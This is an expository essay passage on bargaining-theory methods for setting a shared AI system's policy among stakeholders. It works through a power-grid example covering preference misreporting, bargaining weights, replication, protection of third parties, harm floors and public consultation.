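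Yet a pass/fail desideratum makes the most advantageous lie look natural. Suppose that on a bad day homes would lose power for seven hours without the AI system, six under A, three and a half under B and one under C. The residents would accept three and a half hours, but they ask for a limit of three. B now fails the test, as A does, so the solver scores both at 0 for the residents and C at 90. It picks C five times in seven and A otherwise, as it did when the residents exaggerated their numbers. The residents get 70 and the operator 50. No record could show that the limit is false, because it is a request, not a statement of fact.

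The software that helps people write desiderata could make misreporting worse. An elicitor that can run the solver could try every limit from one hour to seven and recommend the one that gives the resident the best outcome. A resident who accepted that advice might not think of it as lying.

The remedy is to score quantities instead of passes and failures, and to limit the shape of the scores, as in the models of Crawford and Varian. Suppose the solver requires each hour of restored supply, counting from the worst case, to be worth no more than the hour restored before it. The residents' true utilities satisfy this, since going from seven hours without power to six is worth 20 points, the next two and a half hours are worth 16 points an hour, and the last two and a half are worth 12 points an hour. The most exaggerated report the rule allows values every hour equally, which puts A at 15,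 B at 52.5 and C at 90. The solver then picks C one time in ten and B otherwise, which is worth 75 to the operator and 63 to the residents. The residents gain 3 points from lying instead of 10, and the operator loses 5 points instead of 30.

This rule would misrepresent people whose needs really have a threshold, like the family whose ventilator battery lasts two hours. They should be able to claim an exception. An auditor can check the battery's capacity, unlike a bare preference for a three-hour limit.

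## Weighing stakeholders of unequal power

A company that reports its preferences honestly can still tilt the result by reporting them through each of four subsidiaries. A party can also be stronger because it has a better fallback or a larger bargaining weight, which is the exponent the solver applies to its gain. The table shows how each of these changes the Nash solution for the operator. In the baseline, each party has one seat, the weights are equal and the disagreement point is (0, 0). The solution is then policy B, worth (80, 60).

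| What makes the operator stronger | Nash solution |
|---|---|
| A better fallback: it could run its own controller, worth 70 | (90, 40) |
| A larger weight: 0.8, against 0.2 for the residents | (88, 44) |
| More seats: it registers as four identical stakeholders | (88, 44) |
| The better fallback and the larger weight together | (100, 20) |

A fallback depends on what the operator could do alone. Someone sets each weight by entering a number into the solver, and the number of seats depends on who may register.

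### The weighted Nash formula

If the operator's weight is α, the solver picks the feasible point that maximizes

(operator's gain)^α × (residents' gain)^(1 − α)

With α = 0.5, the formula gives the ordinary Nash solution. It goes back to Harsanyi and Selten's *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information* (1972), which studies bargainers with private information. Kalai's *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (1977) derives these weighted rules as the ones that satisfy all of Nash's axioms except symmetry.

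On a straight stretch of the frontier, the solution can be calculated from the points where the extended line meets the axes. The best point on the line gives each party its weight times the value where the line meets that party's axis. The line from A to B meets the axes at 110 for the operator and 220 for the residents. With α = 0.8, the operator gets 0.8 × 110 = 88 and the residents get 0.2 × 220 = 44, from a lottery that picks A 40 per cent of the time and B otherwise. The line from B to C meets the axes at 180 and 108, so α = 0.25 gives (45, 81), from a lottery that picks C 70 per cent of the time and B otherwise. For any weight between about 0.44 and 0.73, the best point on either extended line lies beyond B, so the solution stays at B.

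In *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, Anbarci and Sun (2012) interpret a party's weight as the share of its largest possible gain that it is guaranteed. A party with weight 0.8 gets at least 80 per cent of that gain, which is what it would expect from a lottery that made it dictator with probability 0.8 and left it with its fallback otherwise. They prove that the weighted Nash rule is the only one that meets this guarantee and satisfies Nash's independence axiom. In the grid, the proof starts with the whole triangle under the extended line from A to B. There the guarantee is 88 for the operator and 44 for the residents, and no other point in the triangle gives both of them that much. By the independence axiom, removing the points that no policy can reach doesn't change the choice.

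Every point on the frontier that leaves both parties above their fallbacks is the Nash solution for some weight, so anyone who already favors one of these policies can find a weight to justify it. The parties should therefore agree on the weights before they see the table of utilities.

They also need to agree on the rule first, because the same weight has different effects under different rules. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) mentions Dubra's 2001 weighted Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and adds weights to the rule that sums utilities after rescaling them. In the Kalai-Smorodinsky column of the next table, each party's fraction of its best gain is proportional to its weight.

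| Operator's weight | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Rescaled sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (45, 81) | (32.7, 88.4) | (30, 90) |
| 0.5 | (80, 60) | (72, 64.8) | (80, 60) |
| 0.8 | (88, 44) | (98.9, 22.2) | (100, 20) |

The rescaled sum jumps from B to A at a weight of about 0.69, and the residents lose 40 points at once. The Nash solution responds least to the weights here. It is more sensitive to the shape of the feasible set, as *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) points out, so it gives the operator 80 at equal weights, while Kalai-Smorodinsky gives it 72.

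Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, doubt that anyone can reduce real bargaining power to a single set of weights. One of their solutions uses a range of weights and rejects an option only if some other option scores higher under every weight in the range. Suppose the parties agree only that the operator's weight is between 0.45 and 0.7. Every weight in that range leads to B, so they don't need to agree on an exact one. If the range is 0.4 to 0.6, the rule doesn't reject any mixture from (72, 64.8) to (80, 60), and somebody still has to choose among them.

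### Splitting up and joining together

Kalai's paper also explains why the second and third rows of the first table match. All four subsidiaries are subject to the same policy, so each gets the operator's full utility. The Nash product becomes the operator's gain to the fourth power times the residents' gain, and maximizing it is the same as giving the operator a weight of four fifths. Kalai proved that the weighted Nash solutions are exactly the ones that arise from copying parties in this way.

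Adding copies of the operator doesn't help it under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. The rule requires the operator and the residents to get the same fraction of their best possible gains, and three more parties with the operator's utilities add no new requirement. For the same reason, copies don't help under the egalitarian rule either.

However, this protection depends on the copies sharing one outcome. In *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986), William Thomson considered a party that can divide its gain among its agents as it likes. Suppose the operator's utility is profit, which it can book to any of its four subsidiaries. Each subsidiary could then receive up to 100, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each one about 24.7 per cent of 100 and the residents the same percentage of 90, which results in (98.9, 22.2). The egalitarian rule gives (97.8, 24.4), and the Nash rule still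 gives (88, 44). So the rules that best resist copies of a party are the most vulnerable to a party that splits its money. In *Replication invariance on NTU games* (2001), Calvo Ramón, García and Zarzuelo study both kinds of replication, which they call non-conflictual and conflictual, in games where smaller groups can also cooperate.

Under the Nash rule, merging weakens a party just as splitting up strengthens it. Suppose the residents live in two towns with identical preferences, and each town has a seat. The Nash solution is then (60, 72). If the towns merge into one stakeholder, the solution returns to (80, 60) and the residents lose 12 points. The same thing happens when three people divide a pie. Each gets a third, but if two of them bargain as one, they get half between them, or a quarter each. Economists call this the joint-bargaining paradox or, after John Harsanyi, the Harsanyi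 paradox.

Joining forces can weaken people's bargaining position, a result known as the Harsanyi paradox. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) reports Chae and Heidhues's explanation that a merger turns several rights to speak into one. Vidal-Puga's model preserves those rights. Each coalition first agrees on a proposal, and a random draw then decides which proposal everyone votes on, with each coalition's chance proportional to its size. In an example with three people, two of them can achieve little together because they have private information. If these two join forces, their payoffs fall from about 1.135 to 1.125 each when every coalition has the same chance of proposing, but rise to about 1.167 when larger coalitions propose more often.

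The remedy also gives a coalition a reason to recruit members who contribute nothing. Suppose two people can produce one unit only by working together, so each expects half. If one of them brings in a partner who adds nothing, under Vidal-Puga's formula that pair gets two thirds and the other person gets one third. A company could do the same in bargaining over an AI system's policy by enrolling its suppliers in its bloc.

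The paradox arises only when everyone has to agree. Under majority rule, parties usually gain power by uniting. *The Bargaining Advantages of Combining with Others* (2009) describes three people dividing a fixed sum by majority vote, where two who form a bloc win every time and raise their expected shares from a third to a half each. Smaller groups can sometimes have power even when a deal needs everyone's consent. Suppose three towns can make 90 together, any two can make 70 without the third, and no town can make anything alone. The Nash formula would split the 90 equally, because it considers only what each town gets if everybody fails to agree. Two towns would then refuse their combined 60, since they could make 70 by themselves. Ray and Vohra (2025) write that economists lack a widely applicable account of how to divide a surplus when smaller groups can walk away like this.

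### Who gets how many seats

Designers can remove the reward for registering copies by giving a group the sum of its members' weights. Two towns then have the same combined weight whether or not they merge, as do a company's four subsidiaries and the company itself. Designers still have to decide what to count, which Kolly and Segerie listed among the questions that Dalrymple's plan leaves open.

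Suppose the operator has 2,000 owners and employees, there are 998,000 residents, and the operator pays 75 per cent of the cost of building the AI system and would bear 20 per cent of the expected harm if the system failed. Depending on whether the weights are based on number of people, share of cost or share of expected harm, the weighted Nash solution ranges from C, at one end of the frontier, to a point slightly past B on the way to A.

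| What earns weight | Operator's weight | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.002 | (30, 90) |
| Organised parties, one seat each | 0.5 | (80, 60) |
| Contribution to the cost | 0.75 | (82.5, 55) |
| Exposure to the risk | 0.2 | (36, 86.4) |

Weighting stakeholder groups by the number of people in them is the easiest rule to defend and the hardest to cheat, but here it gives the operator so little weight that the operator's costs hardly matter. It also ignores how much each person has at stake, so a million people with a slight preference could outweigh a hospital with far more to lose.

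Giving each state one vote, as the United Nations General Assembly does, protects small countries. But it gives each citizen of a large country far less weight than a citizen of a small one, and a state could gain votes by dividing. Companies could do this even more easily, so designers who give votes to organisations should allocate them according to who controls each one.

Weighting parties by their contributions has a practical advantage, because somebody has to pay for the system. The International Monetary Fund distributes most of its votes roughly this way. But residents would then have to buy influence over their own heating. A party should probably be able to recover its costs from the others without also getting a larger say over who loses power.

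Exposure to risk is the most appealing basis for weights in an AI dispute, because it gives the most weight to those whom a failure would hurt most. It is also the only one of these rules that would count the neighbouring region, which so far has no weight. But exposure is hard to measure. Because it depends on the policy (the residents run a greater risk under A than under C), designers would have to estimate it before choosing one. Every party would also have a reason to exaggerate its vulnerability.

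### Patience and control of the agenda

Some economists treat bargaining weights as something to discover. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers, each refusal reduces the value left to divide, and the split is nearly equal when both parties are equally patient and lose little from delay. Suppose that each month's delay reduces the value of a deal by 2 per cent for the operator and by 8 per cent for the residents, whose homes are cold.

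The residents will accept 92 per cent of what they could get by proposing next month, and the operator will accept 98 per cent of what it could get. Together, these conditions give the operator 81.3 per cent of the pie if it proposes first and 79.7 per cent if the residents do. As offers come faster, the advantage of going first disappears, and each party's weight approaches the other's rate of loss divided by the sum of the two rates. Here the operator's weight is 8/(2 + 8) = 0.8, which corresponds to (88, 44) in the grid. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky established this link between patience and weights in 1986.

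Anbarci and Sun describe later models with several parties in which a random draw chooses the next proposer. When talks are very unlikely to collapse after a refusal, each party's bargaining weight equals its chance of being the proposer. An operator whose engineers draft four out of five proposals would have a weight of 0.8 for that reason alone. In another model, by Hans Carlsson, bargainers make small errors in their demands, and the weights depend on a fixed rule for dividing whatever they leave unclaimed.

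These results help predict what negotiators will do, but they are a poor guide to what a solver should do. The residents are impatient because they are cold, so giving them a smaller weight would penalize them for their need. Rich parties can also usually wait longer than poor ones. A designer who sets weights by watching real negotiations would copy these inequalities into the AI system's policy.

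### When forecasts differ

Harsanyi's theorem gives a sum of utilities with fixed weights if the parties share one forecast. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that when their forecasts differ, the weights in a Pareto-optimal policy can change after the parties have agreed.

In Critch's example, a robot must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice everything when the cake is red and Bob everything when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split. A robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't do as well for both, because it splits the cake when Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds and otherwise gives all of it to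 the same person regardless of colour.

Critch's general result follows in three steps, which Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, set out more simply:

1. Because the parties can choose among policies at random, any Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of their expected utilities, with each party's average taken using its own forecast.
2. That sum is also the expected utility of one imaginary decision-maker who is unsure which of two worlds is real. In one world, the operator's forecast is right and only the operator's utility counts. In the other, the same is true of the residents. The initial weights are the probabilities of the two worlds.
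3. As evidence arrives, this decision-maker raises the probability of whichever world predicted it better. Each party's weight is therefore its initial weight times the probability that its forecast gave to everything observed so far, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1.

The weights in this sum work like the weights in training on a weighted sum of rewards, and they are not the exponents in the Nash formula. The system therefore runs A when the operator's weight is above two thirds, C when it is below three eighths, and B in between.

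Suppose again that the operator puts the chance of a harsh winter at 10 per cent and the residents at 90 per cent. They start with equal weights, so the AI system runs B in the first year. If that winter is mild, the operator's weight rises to 0.9 and the system switches to A. If it is harsh, the operator's weight falls to 0.1 and the system switches to C. One winter of each kind restores equal weights. If the forecasts were closer, at 45 and 55 per cent, the system would switch to C only after three more harsh winters than mild ones, and to A only after four more mild winters than harsh ones.

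Both sides like this arrangement in advance. If we assume for simplicity that the winter doesn't affect what the policies are worth, then in the second year the operator expects 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 30 = 93 and the residents expect 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 20 = 83, whereas B would give them 80 and 60. Without the bet, both would be worse off by their own estimates, and in that sense the shifting weights are efficient.

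The losing side may see the policy differently once the winter is over. After a mild winter, the residents get 20 points instead of 60 because their forecast was poor, even though they need heat just as much. As with the winter bet in policy D, the gain comes only from contradictory forecasts. At any single forecast, the two sides' second-year utilities add up to 120, compared with 140 under policy B. Critch notes that the policy behaves as if it were learning whose values are correct, an interpretation he calls a bit unnatural.

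Such an agreement may not last either. Critch and Russell say that it can help only if the parties are still willing to uphold it after their bets have been settled. An operator that could get 70 alone would leave as soon as the system switched to C, which is worth 30 to the operator. Critch's theorem does not account for fallbacks, and a policy that serves only one party can satisfy it.

The shift in weights would also benefit whoever forecasts best. A grid company employs meteorologists and engineers, so over the years it would probably gain control at the residents' expense. The theorem assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees. Critch suggests that parties with private evidence might give up some of their weight in exchange for each other's evidence. Pooling the evidence before signing would shrink the parties' bets on their own forecasts, and adopting a single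 official forecast would remove the bets and keep the weights fixed. For essential services, a single forecast seems worth losing some expected gains, because residents can't insure themselves against a change in the AI system's priorities.

### Measuring one party's influence on another

When a system learns from many people's feedback, the weight assigned to each person can differ from that person's actual influence. Wojtowicz and colleagues provide a way to measure the effect. They assume that each person gives a weight to each of a list of measurable features, and they summarize a trained model by an "impact" vector, which records how much of each feature the model's choices deliver compared with choosing at random. A person's welfare is the sum of the vector's entries, each multiplied by that person's weight for the feature.

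Suppose there are two features, hours of supply and money saved. The residents weight them 2 and 1, and the operator weights them 1 and 4. A model trained without the operator's feedback has an impact of (0.3, −0.1), which is worth 0.5 to the residents and −0.1 to the operator. Adding the operator's feedback moves the impact to (0.1, 0.2), which is worth 0.4 to the residents and 0.9 to the operator. The feedback raises the operator's value by 1.0 and lowers the residents' value by 0.1.

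An auditor could repeat this for every pair of stakeholders to see who is made worse off by whose influence. The comparison is less exact than it looks because the method estimates how strongly people feel partly from how consistently they choose, so someone who answers carefully will seem to care more than someone who answers in a hurry.

The same framework lets designers maximize a weighted total of everyone's welfare while requiring that no person or group lose more than a stated amount. The operator could then have a large weight without being able to impose unlimited losses on the residents.

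### Should weights mirror power or correct it?

The argument for weighting stakeholders by their power is that strong parties must want to join. Critch argues that it is pointless to debate whose values a shared AI system should serve if the powerful would rather build their own. Two countries that can't agree on a joint system may race each other, leaving both with less time to make their systems safe.

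In *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* (2026), written with the AI model Claude, Ammann is more optimistic about unequal gains. She concedes that trade usually gives each party gains in proportion to what it already has. Suppose Alice has two units of resources, Bob has one, and everyone's resources double every year. Bob is then always one year behind Alice. Ammann thinks this may be acceptable if everyone's resources really do grow this way. She also expects very powerful actors, including AI systems, to join a coalition if cooperation offers enough and attacking has enough downsides.

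Whether the example applies depends on what the parties are dividing. A family whose ventilator stops tonight can't wait a year to reach Alice's standard of living. The gap between Alice and Bob also doubles each year, which matters if she can use her extra resources against him. The right to decide what an AI system does doesn't double, so if one side gets more of it, the other gets less.

People who want weights to correct for unequal power argue that being strong doesn't make a party deserve more. In the grid, the residents are weak because they can't generate their own electricity, which is also why they need a say in how the AI system shares it out. One objection is that a strong party will refuse to join if the correction goes too far.

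This reply largely fails under the weighted Nash formula. Suppose the operator could get 70 by running its own controller, and the disagreement point includes that number. If the residents have 90 per cent of the weight, the solution is still policy B, which is worth 80 to the operator. At 95 per cent, the operator gets 75.5. Any weight above zero leaves the operator above its fallback, so the calculation already includes its power. Giving it a large weight as well counts the same power twice, which is how the last row of the first table reaches policy A.

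Fallbacks should therefore represent what parties can do alone, and weights should represent other things, such as the number of people affected or their exposure to harm. A strong party still has an advantage, because weights divide only the gains above the fallbacks. Weights can also correct for unequal power only so far before a strong party leaves. An operator that expects 75.5 from the agreement and believes it could get 70 alone gains only 5.5 by agreeing, so a slightly more optimistic estimate of its own controller would be enough to make it leave.

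## Protecting people who have no seat

Policy B makes up the shortfall with power from a neighbouring region, but the utility values so far don't include the people who live there. Suppose their present supply gives them a utility of 40. This would fall to 10 under A, because shortages spread over the shared power lines, and to 0 under B, because they lose the power that the AI system takes. It would rise to 80 under C, because the large reserves steady their supply too.

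The table shows the Nash solution for four positions the neighbours could be in. The operator and the residents still get (0, 0) if their talks fail.

| The neighbours' position | What the solver picks | Operator | Residents | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody counts them | B | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| They can refuse to supply power | A three times in seven, otherwise C | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| A floor keeps them at 40 or more | B or C with equal probability | 55 | 75 | 40 |
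| They have a seat, with a fallback of 40 | C | 30 | 90 | 80 |

In the first row, the neighbours fall from 40 to 0, but this loss doesn't lower the product the solver maximizes, because neither of its two factors includes them.

The floor requires the chosen policy to leave the neighbours with at least 40 on average. A lottery that picks C with probability q and B otherwise gives them 80q, so q must be at least one half. The operator and the residents still bargain over everything the floor allows. Their product, (80 − 50q)(60 + 30q), falls as q rises, so they choose q = one half, which gives them (55, 75) and a product of 4,125. Using A instead of B lowers the product, since the lottery between A and C that just meets the floor gives them (70, 50) and a product of 3,500.

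If the neighbours have a seat, their gain over 40 becomes a third factor in the product. The even lottery between B and C gives them no gain, so its product is now 0. C's product is 30 × 90 × 40 = 108,000. Replacing C with B one time in ten lowers the product to 97,440, and replacing it with A one time in ten lowers it to 101,343, so the solution is C with certainty. The floor lets the neighbours keep what they have, while the seat also gives them a share of what the AI system adds. That share takes another 25 points from the operator.

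The neighbours get more than the floor guarantees if they control the switch on the power line. Their refusal rules out B, and the lottery that replaces it happens to be worth 50 to them, although nobody has asked what they want.

The floor of 40 holds only on average. If a single draw settles the policy for as long as the system is in use, the neighbours end up with either 0 or 80. A floor that had to hold for every outcome of the draw would rule out both A and B, leaving only C, the same result as giving the neighbours a seat. Whoever sets the floor therefore needs to specify whether it applies to the average or to every outcome, a choice that makes a 25-point difference to the operator in the grid.

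The residents gain from each step that protects the neighbours, going from 60 to 75 to 90. They would probably campaign for a neighbours' seat out of self-interest, and the operator would resist it for the same reason. An argument about who deserves protection can therefore be a continuation of the original dispute.

The operator may also leave. If the neighbours keep an average of 40, the operator can get at most 70 from any lottery, which is what it expected from running its own controller. If it expected 71, no policy could meet the floor and still give the operator enough to stay. The floor would then protect the neighbours only if the law also applied it to controllers that the bargaining solver hadn't chosen.

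### Why the axioms miss them

Adding the neighbours to the calculation doesn't make B inefficient. Any policy that is better for them than B is worse for the operator or the residents, so B is still Pareto-optimal with three parties. More generally, a policy on the frontier for the parties to a bargain stays there when other people are added, provided no other policy gives the original parties exactly the same utilities. Under that condition, adding people can add policies to the frontier but can't remove any. An efficient bargain can therefore be arbitrarily bad for everyone outside it.

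The fairness axioms don't protect the neighbours either. Symmetry compares the parties with each other, and individual monotonicity protects a party when new options appear. Requiring that everyone get at least their fallback would rule out B if it applied to the neighbours, but it too covers only the parties. Choosing a different rule makes little difference. With two seats, the utilitarian rule also leaves the neighbours at 0, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule leaves them at 12.8, and the egalitarian rule leaves them at 20.

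Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, apply social choice theory to every stage of building an AI system and define stakeholders as everyone the system affects. They concede that their formal framework can help evaluate attempts to find and empower marginalised groups but can't replace those attempts. They put the decision whether to use an AI system for the purpose at all before every other decision, and write that people often dismiss harm to third parties as an outside issue at that stage. In the grid example, the neighbours would have the most to say at that stage, before the engineers had written B.

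### Morality as a bargain

Philosophers ran into this problem when they tried to derive morality from a bargain. Contractarians hold that moral rules bind people because self-interested people would agree to them for mutual advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) as the most complete modern version. In Gauthier's theory, each person compares their concession from their best outcome with the others' concessions, and the parties choose the agreement that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. With two parties this leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so the operator and the residents would each concede 28 per cent.

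Gauthier saw that the starting point could spoil such a bargain, so he added a condition, adapted from John Locke, that nobody may have made themselves better off by making others worse off. An operator that cut off the residents' supply to improve its bargaining position would violate this condition. If the condition also applied to the agreement, it would amount to the floor and rule out B, in which two parties light their homes with a third party's power.

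The weak point is Gauthier's reason for the condition. He argued that people won't reliably keep an agreement that grew out of coercion, so bargainers who want compliance should start from positions that nobody reached by force. This gives the operator a good reason to treat the residents fairly, because it needs them to pay their bills. It gives the operator a weaker reason to treat the neighbours fairly if they can't disconnect the line, and no reason to treat people fairly if they can neither help nor obstruct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a party to the contract must be able to contribute something, or at least to threaten the arrangement.

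*As deficiências e o contrato social* (Nussbaum, 2010) opens with a passage in which Gauthier calls care for disabled people the primary problem. He writes that when the services someone needs cost more than anything they could produce, talk of enabling productive lives covers up an issue that nobody wants to face.

Martha Nussbaum argues in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that the whole contract tradition fails three groups: people with physical or mental impairments, citizens of other countries, and animals. The Hedgehog Review's *Human Dignity and Justice* (2007) traces her objection to an assumption that the people who make the contract are also the people who are owed justice. The same assumption is built into the grid's solver, which computes utilities only for the parties on its list.

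Critics usually extend the list. Eggers reports in *Applied ethics* the common charge that contractarians can't give children, disabled people, future generations or animals anything like the moral status most people think they have. Eva Kittay adds carers, whose needs a contract tends to underestimate because it leaves out the people they look after. Carole Pateman and Charles Mills use the contract to explain oppression, arguing that men, and white people, have in effect agreed among themselves to exploit everyone else. B is a small agreement of that type, since the people at the table gain at the expense of somebody who isn't there.

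The neighbours are an easy case because they can withhold electricity and hire a lawyer, and only people who know they exist could make them worse off. The grid's customers in 2080 and the fish in the river behind the village's hydroelectric plant have none of these advantages.

### Can a bargain make room for them?

Defenders of contractarianism have tried to show that self-interested bargainers would protect the vulnerable. Lawrence Becker argued in 2005 that many disabled people can contribute if others accommodate them, so including them benefits everyone. For those who can't, Becker proposed social insurance, which healthy people would buy because they might need it later. But people who know they are healthy will refuse to pay the same premium as people who are already ill. If care costs £50,000 a year and a healthy person has a one in a hundred chance of needing it, the fair premium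 is £500 for that person and £50,000 for someone who already needs care. The scheme works only if people agree before they know whether they are healthy, and a contractarian has trouble explaining why they should. Insurance also can't protect future generations, because nobody alive today risks being born into one.

Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers (2005) argued that vulnerable people help to create trust when they rely on others without expecting betrayal, and that trust makes agreements easier to enforce. A patient can therefore contribute by trusting others. This account counts more people as contributors, but it makes protection depend on whether the people who need it most are trusting, and it doesn't protect anyone who is unable to trust.

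Andrew Cohen replies that a party to a contract can bring somebody else in. If Bob signs a contract with Jane only on condition that she accepts duties towards his dog, Rosko, then Rosko has a moral standing of his own. Julia Tanner objected in 2013 that this standing depends on what the contractors happen to care about, so they may protect pets and ignore rats. In the grid, if the residents rated B at 45 instead of 60 because they disliked what it does to the neighbours, the solver would pick C three times in ten. The neighbours would get 24, which is better than 0 but well below the 40 they have now. Some designers want to keep out spite by removing people's preferences about each other from the calculation, but that would remove this sympathy too.

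Another reply comes from Vanderschraaf (2011), who argues in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* that critics wrongly assume a society based on mutual advantage would benefit only contributors. His argument uses a model in which people meet repeatedly. Suppose each able member of a group gives up 1 a year to help a vulnerable person and gains 2 a year from cooperating with the other members, and the group shuns anyone who refuses to help. Refusing saves 1 and loses 2, so even selfish members help.

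But a group that ignored the vulnerable and shunned nobody would also be stable, and each able member would be better off by 1 a year. *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection* similarly argues that a convention of giving aid isn't mutually advantageous, and concludes that on David Hume's theory such a convention creates duties of humanity but not of justice. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* separates the charge that such a theory cannot protect the vulnerable from the charge that it merely might not. Vanderschraaf's model answers the first charge, since a single working example is enough, but not the second. *Sharing with the vulnerable* (Eriksson 2022) examines Vanderschraaf's theory in detail, and a later essay in Swedish (Eriksson 2024) goes through the replies and finds that none of them solves the problem.

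Bargainers may protect people who have no seat. But a designer of an AI system who wants to guarantee that protection seems to have to add it to the bargain, either by appointing someone to represent those people or by limiting what the parties can agree to.

### Guardians

A guardian reports utilities and a fallback on behalf of people who can't report their own. Bachmann and colleagues suggest advocacy groups, civil society organisations or regulators as guardians, partly because most of the people affected won't have the technical knowledge to take part themselves. Guardians are almost the only option for animals and future generations.

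The guardian is hard to check because the people it represents can't dismiss it and often can't tell it that it is wrong. The seated parties also have an interest in who is appointed. Suppose the guardian only reports the neighbours' present level, which the solver uses as a floor. Up to about 50, each extra point it reports lowers the operator's score by 0.625 of a point and raises the residents' by 0.375. The operator will therefore look for a guardian who thinks the neighbours are doing badly, and the residents for one who thinks they are doing well. An independent appointments body would help if its members had no financial ties to either side, including through their electricity bills.

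A guardian with a full seat can also block everything. Suppose a guardian for the river rates the present state at 50 and every proposed policy at 45, because all the policies would run the hydroelectric plant a little harder. Then no policy puts every party above its fallback, and the solver returns the status quo. With guardians for the river, the climate, children and people not yet born, this would happen often. Designers can limit a guardian to setting a floor, or give it a seat without a veto, but then they have to decide how much loss the river should bear.

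### Floors written into the specification

The Safeguarded AI programme offers a way to protect everyone without listing them. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis gives an example of a safety specification that caps the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Ammann's 2026 thesis keeps this comparison with an inactive AI.

The specification compares each possible future under a policy with the same future if the AI does nothing. Suppose a simulator generates 1,000 possible winters, each with its own weather and equipment failures. If the AI does nothing, a patient at the neighbours' clinic comes to harm in 30 of them. Under B, the patient comes to harm in 70, including 20 of those 30. B therefore causes harm in 50 winters and prevents it in 10. The overall risk rises by only 4 percentage points, but the limit applies to the 50 winters in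 which B causes harm, or 5 per cent, so B fails if the limit is 1 per cent.

This is stricter than comparing totals, because rescuing one person doesn't justify injuring another. It also covers the neighbours even if no one invites them to the bargaining. A verifier would reject B before the bargaining started, and the parties would choose among the remaining policies.

Such a floor covers only the people and kinds of harm that the formal model includes. If the modellers forgot a patient, the model would count no harm to that patient in any of the 1,000 winters. If they defined harm as physical injury, a policy could leave the neighbours in the dark every evening without breaching the limit. Dalrymple acknowledged in the thesis that even a fully transparent model can encode bias in its parameters and structure, in ways that are hard to notice.

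The protection also depends on the baseline. If the neighbours' own power station is about to close, doing nothing might leave them at 20 instead of 40. A floor at 20 gives a solution of (67.5, 67.5), with the neighbours at 20, so the policy may take from them whatever they were going to lose anyway. A floor based on doing nothing also gives outsiders no share of the benefits, so people who are badly off today can stay that way while the AI system makes everyone around them richer.

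The limit on the probability of harm can't be zero, because almost any large system will harm somebody in some possible future. Somebody has to choose a number, such as 1 per cent or one in a million, and that choice will favour whoever makes it. Dalrymple's worry about specifications that don't reflect everyone affected applies to this number too. Ammann asks how such choices can be legitimate for the people they affect, and how to reduce the harms instead of leaving outsiders to bear them. People who had no part in choosing the policy have as strong a claim to help set the floor that protects them as to help choose the policy.

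### Compensation

If the neighbours' losses can be measured in money, the parties could choose any option and pay for the damage. Suppose utilities are in thousands of pounds, and the operator and the residents must compensate the neighbours whenever the neighbours end up below 40. B produces 140 for the two parties, but they owe 40 in compensation, which leaves 100. A leaves 90. C produces 120 and requires no compensation, so they choose C, and the residents pay the operator £30,000 to split the total evenly. B doesn't need to be banned, because the duty to pay makes it worse for the parties than C.

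This depends on the neighbours getting paid. If only two claims in five succeed, B's expected bill drops to £16,000 and B becomes the best choice again, at 124 against 120. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes the present law as patchy and confused, with gaps that will leave some people harmed by AI without redress. The committee found that people often don't know an AI system is affecting them, which makes claiming difficult. It also found that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less powerful and less able to prevent the harm. If the company that trains the grid controller can pass every claim to the operator, it has little reason to train a safer one.

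Money also can't make up for some losses, such as a death at the clinic. The parties can't pay people who aren't born yet, although they could pay into a fund for them. Compensation suits small, common and measurable losses, and a floor suits the rest. If engineers can identify an affected group in advance and the policy uses that group's resources, as B does, the group should have a seat.

### Asking the public

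A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery, who are given time and expert advice and asked for recommendations. It can help set the limits that the other remedies need, such as how much harm to outsiders is acceptable. In the past two years, a company, a county and a state have each asked the public about AI rules.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a test of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with that ranking about 80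 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers turned these gaps into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a person read the responses and drafted amendments. In the other, a model did the whole job, which was faster but missed some things, such as how participants wanted the system to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's internal reviewers weighed the proposals against its safety policy and product plans, then adopted some, put off others and rejected the rest. They were less likely to accept changes to the highest-ranking rules in the Model Spec. OpenAI lists as limitations that it chose the prompts and that it didn't show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. It says more deliberation and expert input should come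 before bigger changes. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

OpenAI also concedes that the participants judged differences in behaviour in isolation, without weighing trade-offs between principles. Parties gain from a bargain by giving up one thing to get another, and a solver couldn't work out from the rankings what each participant would trade.

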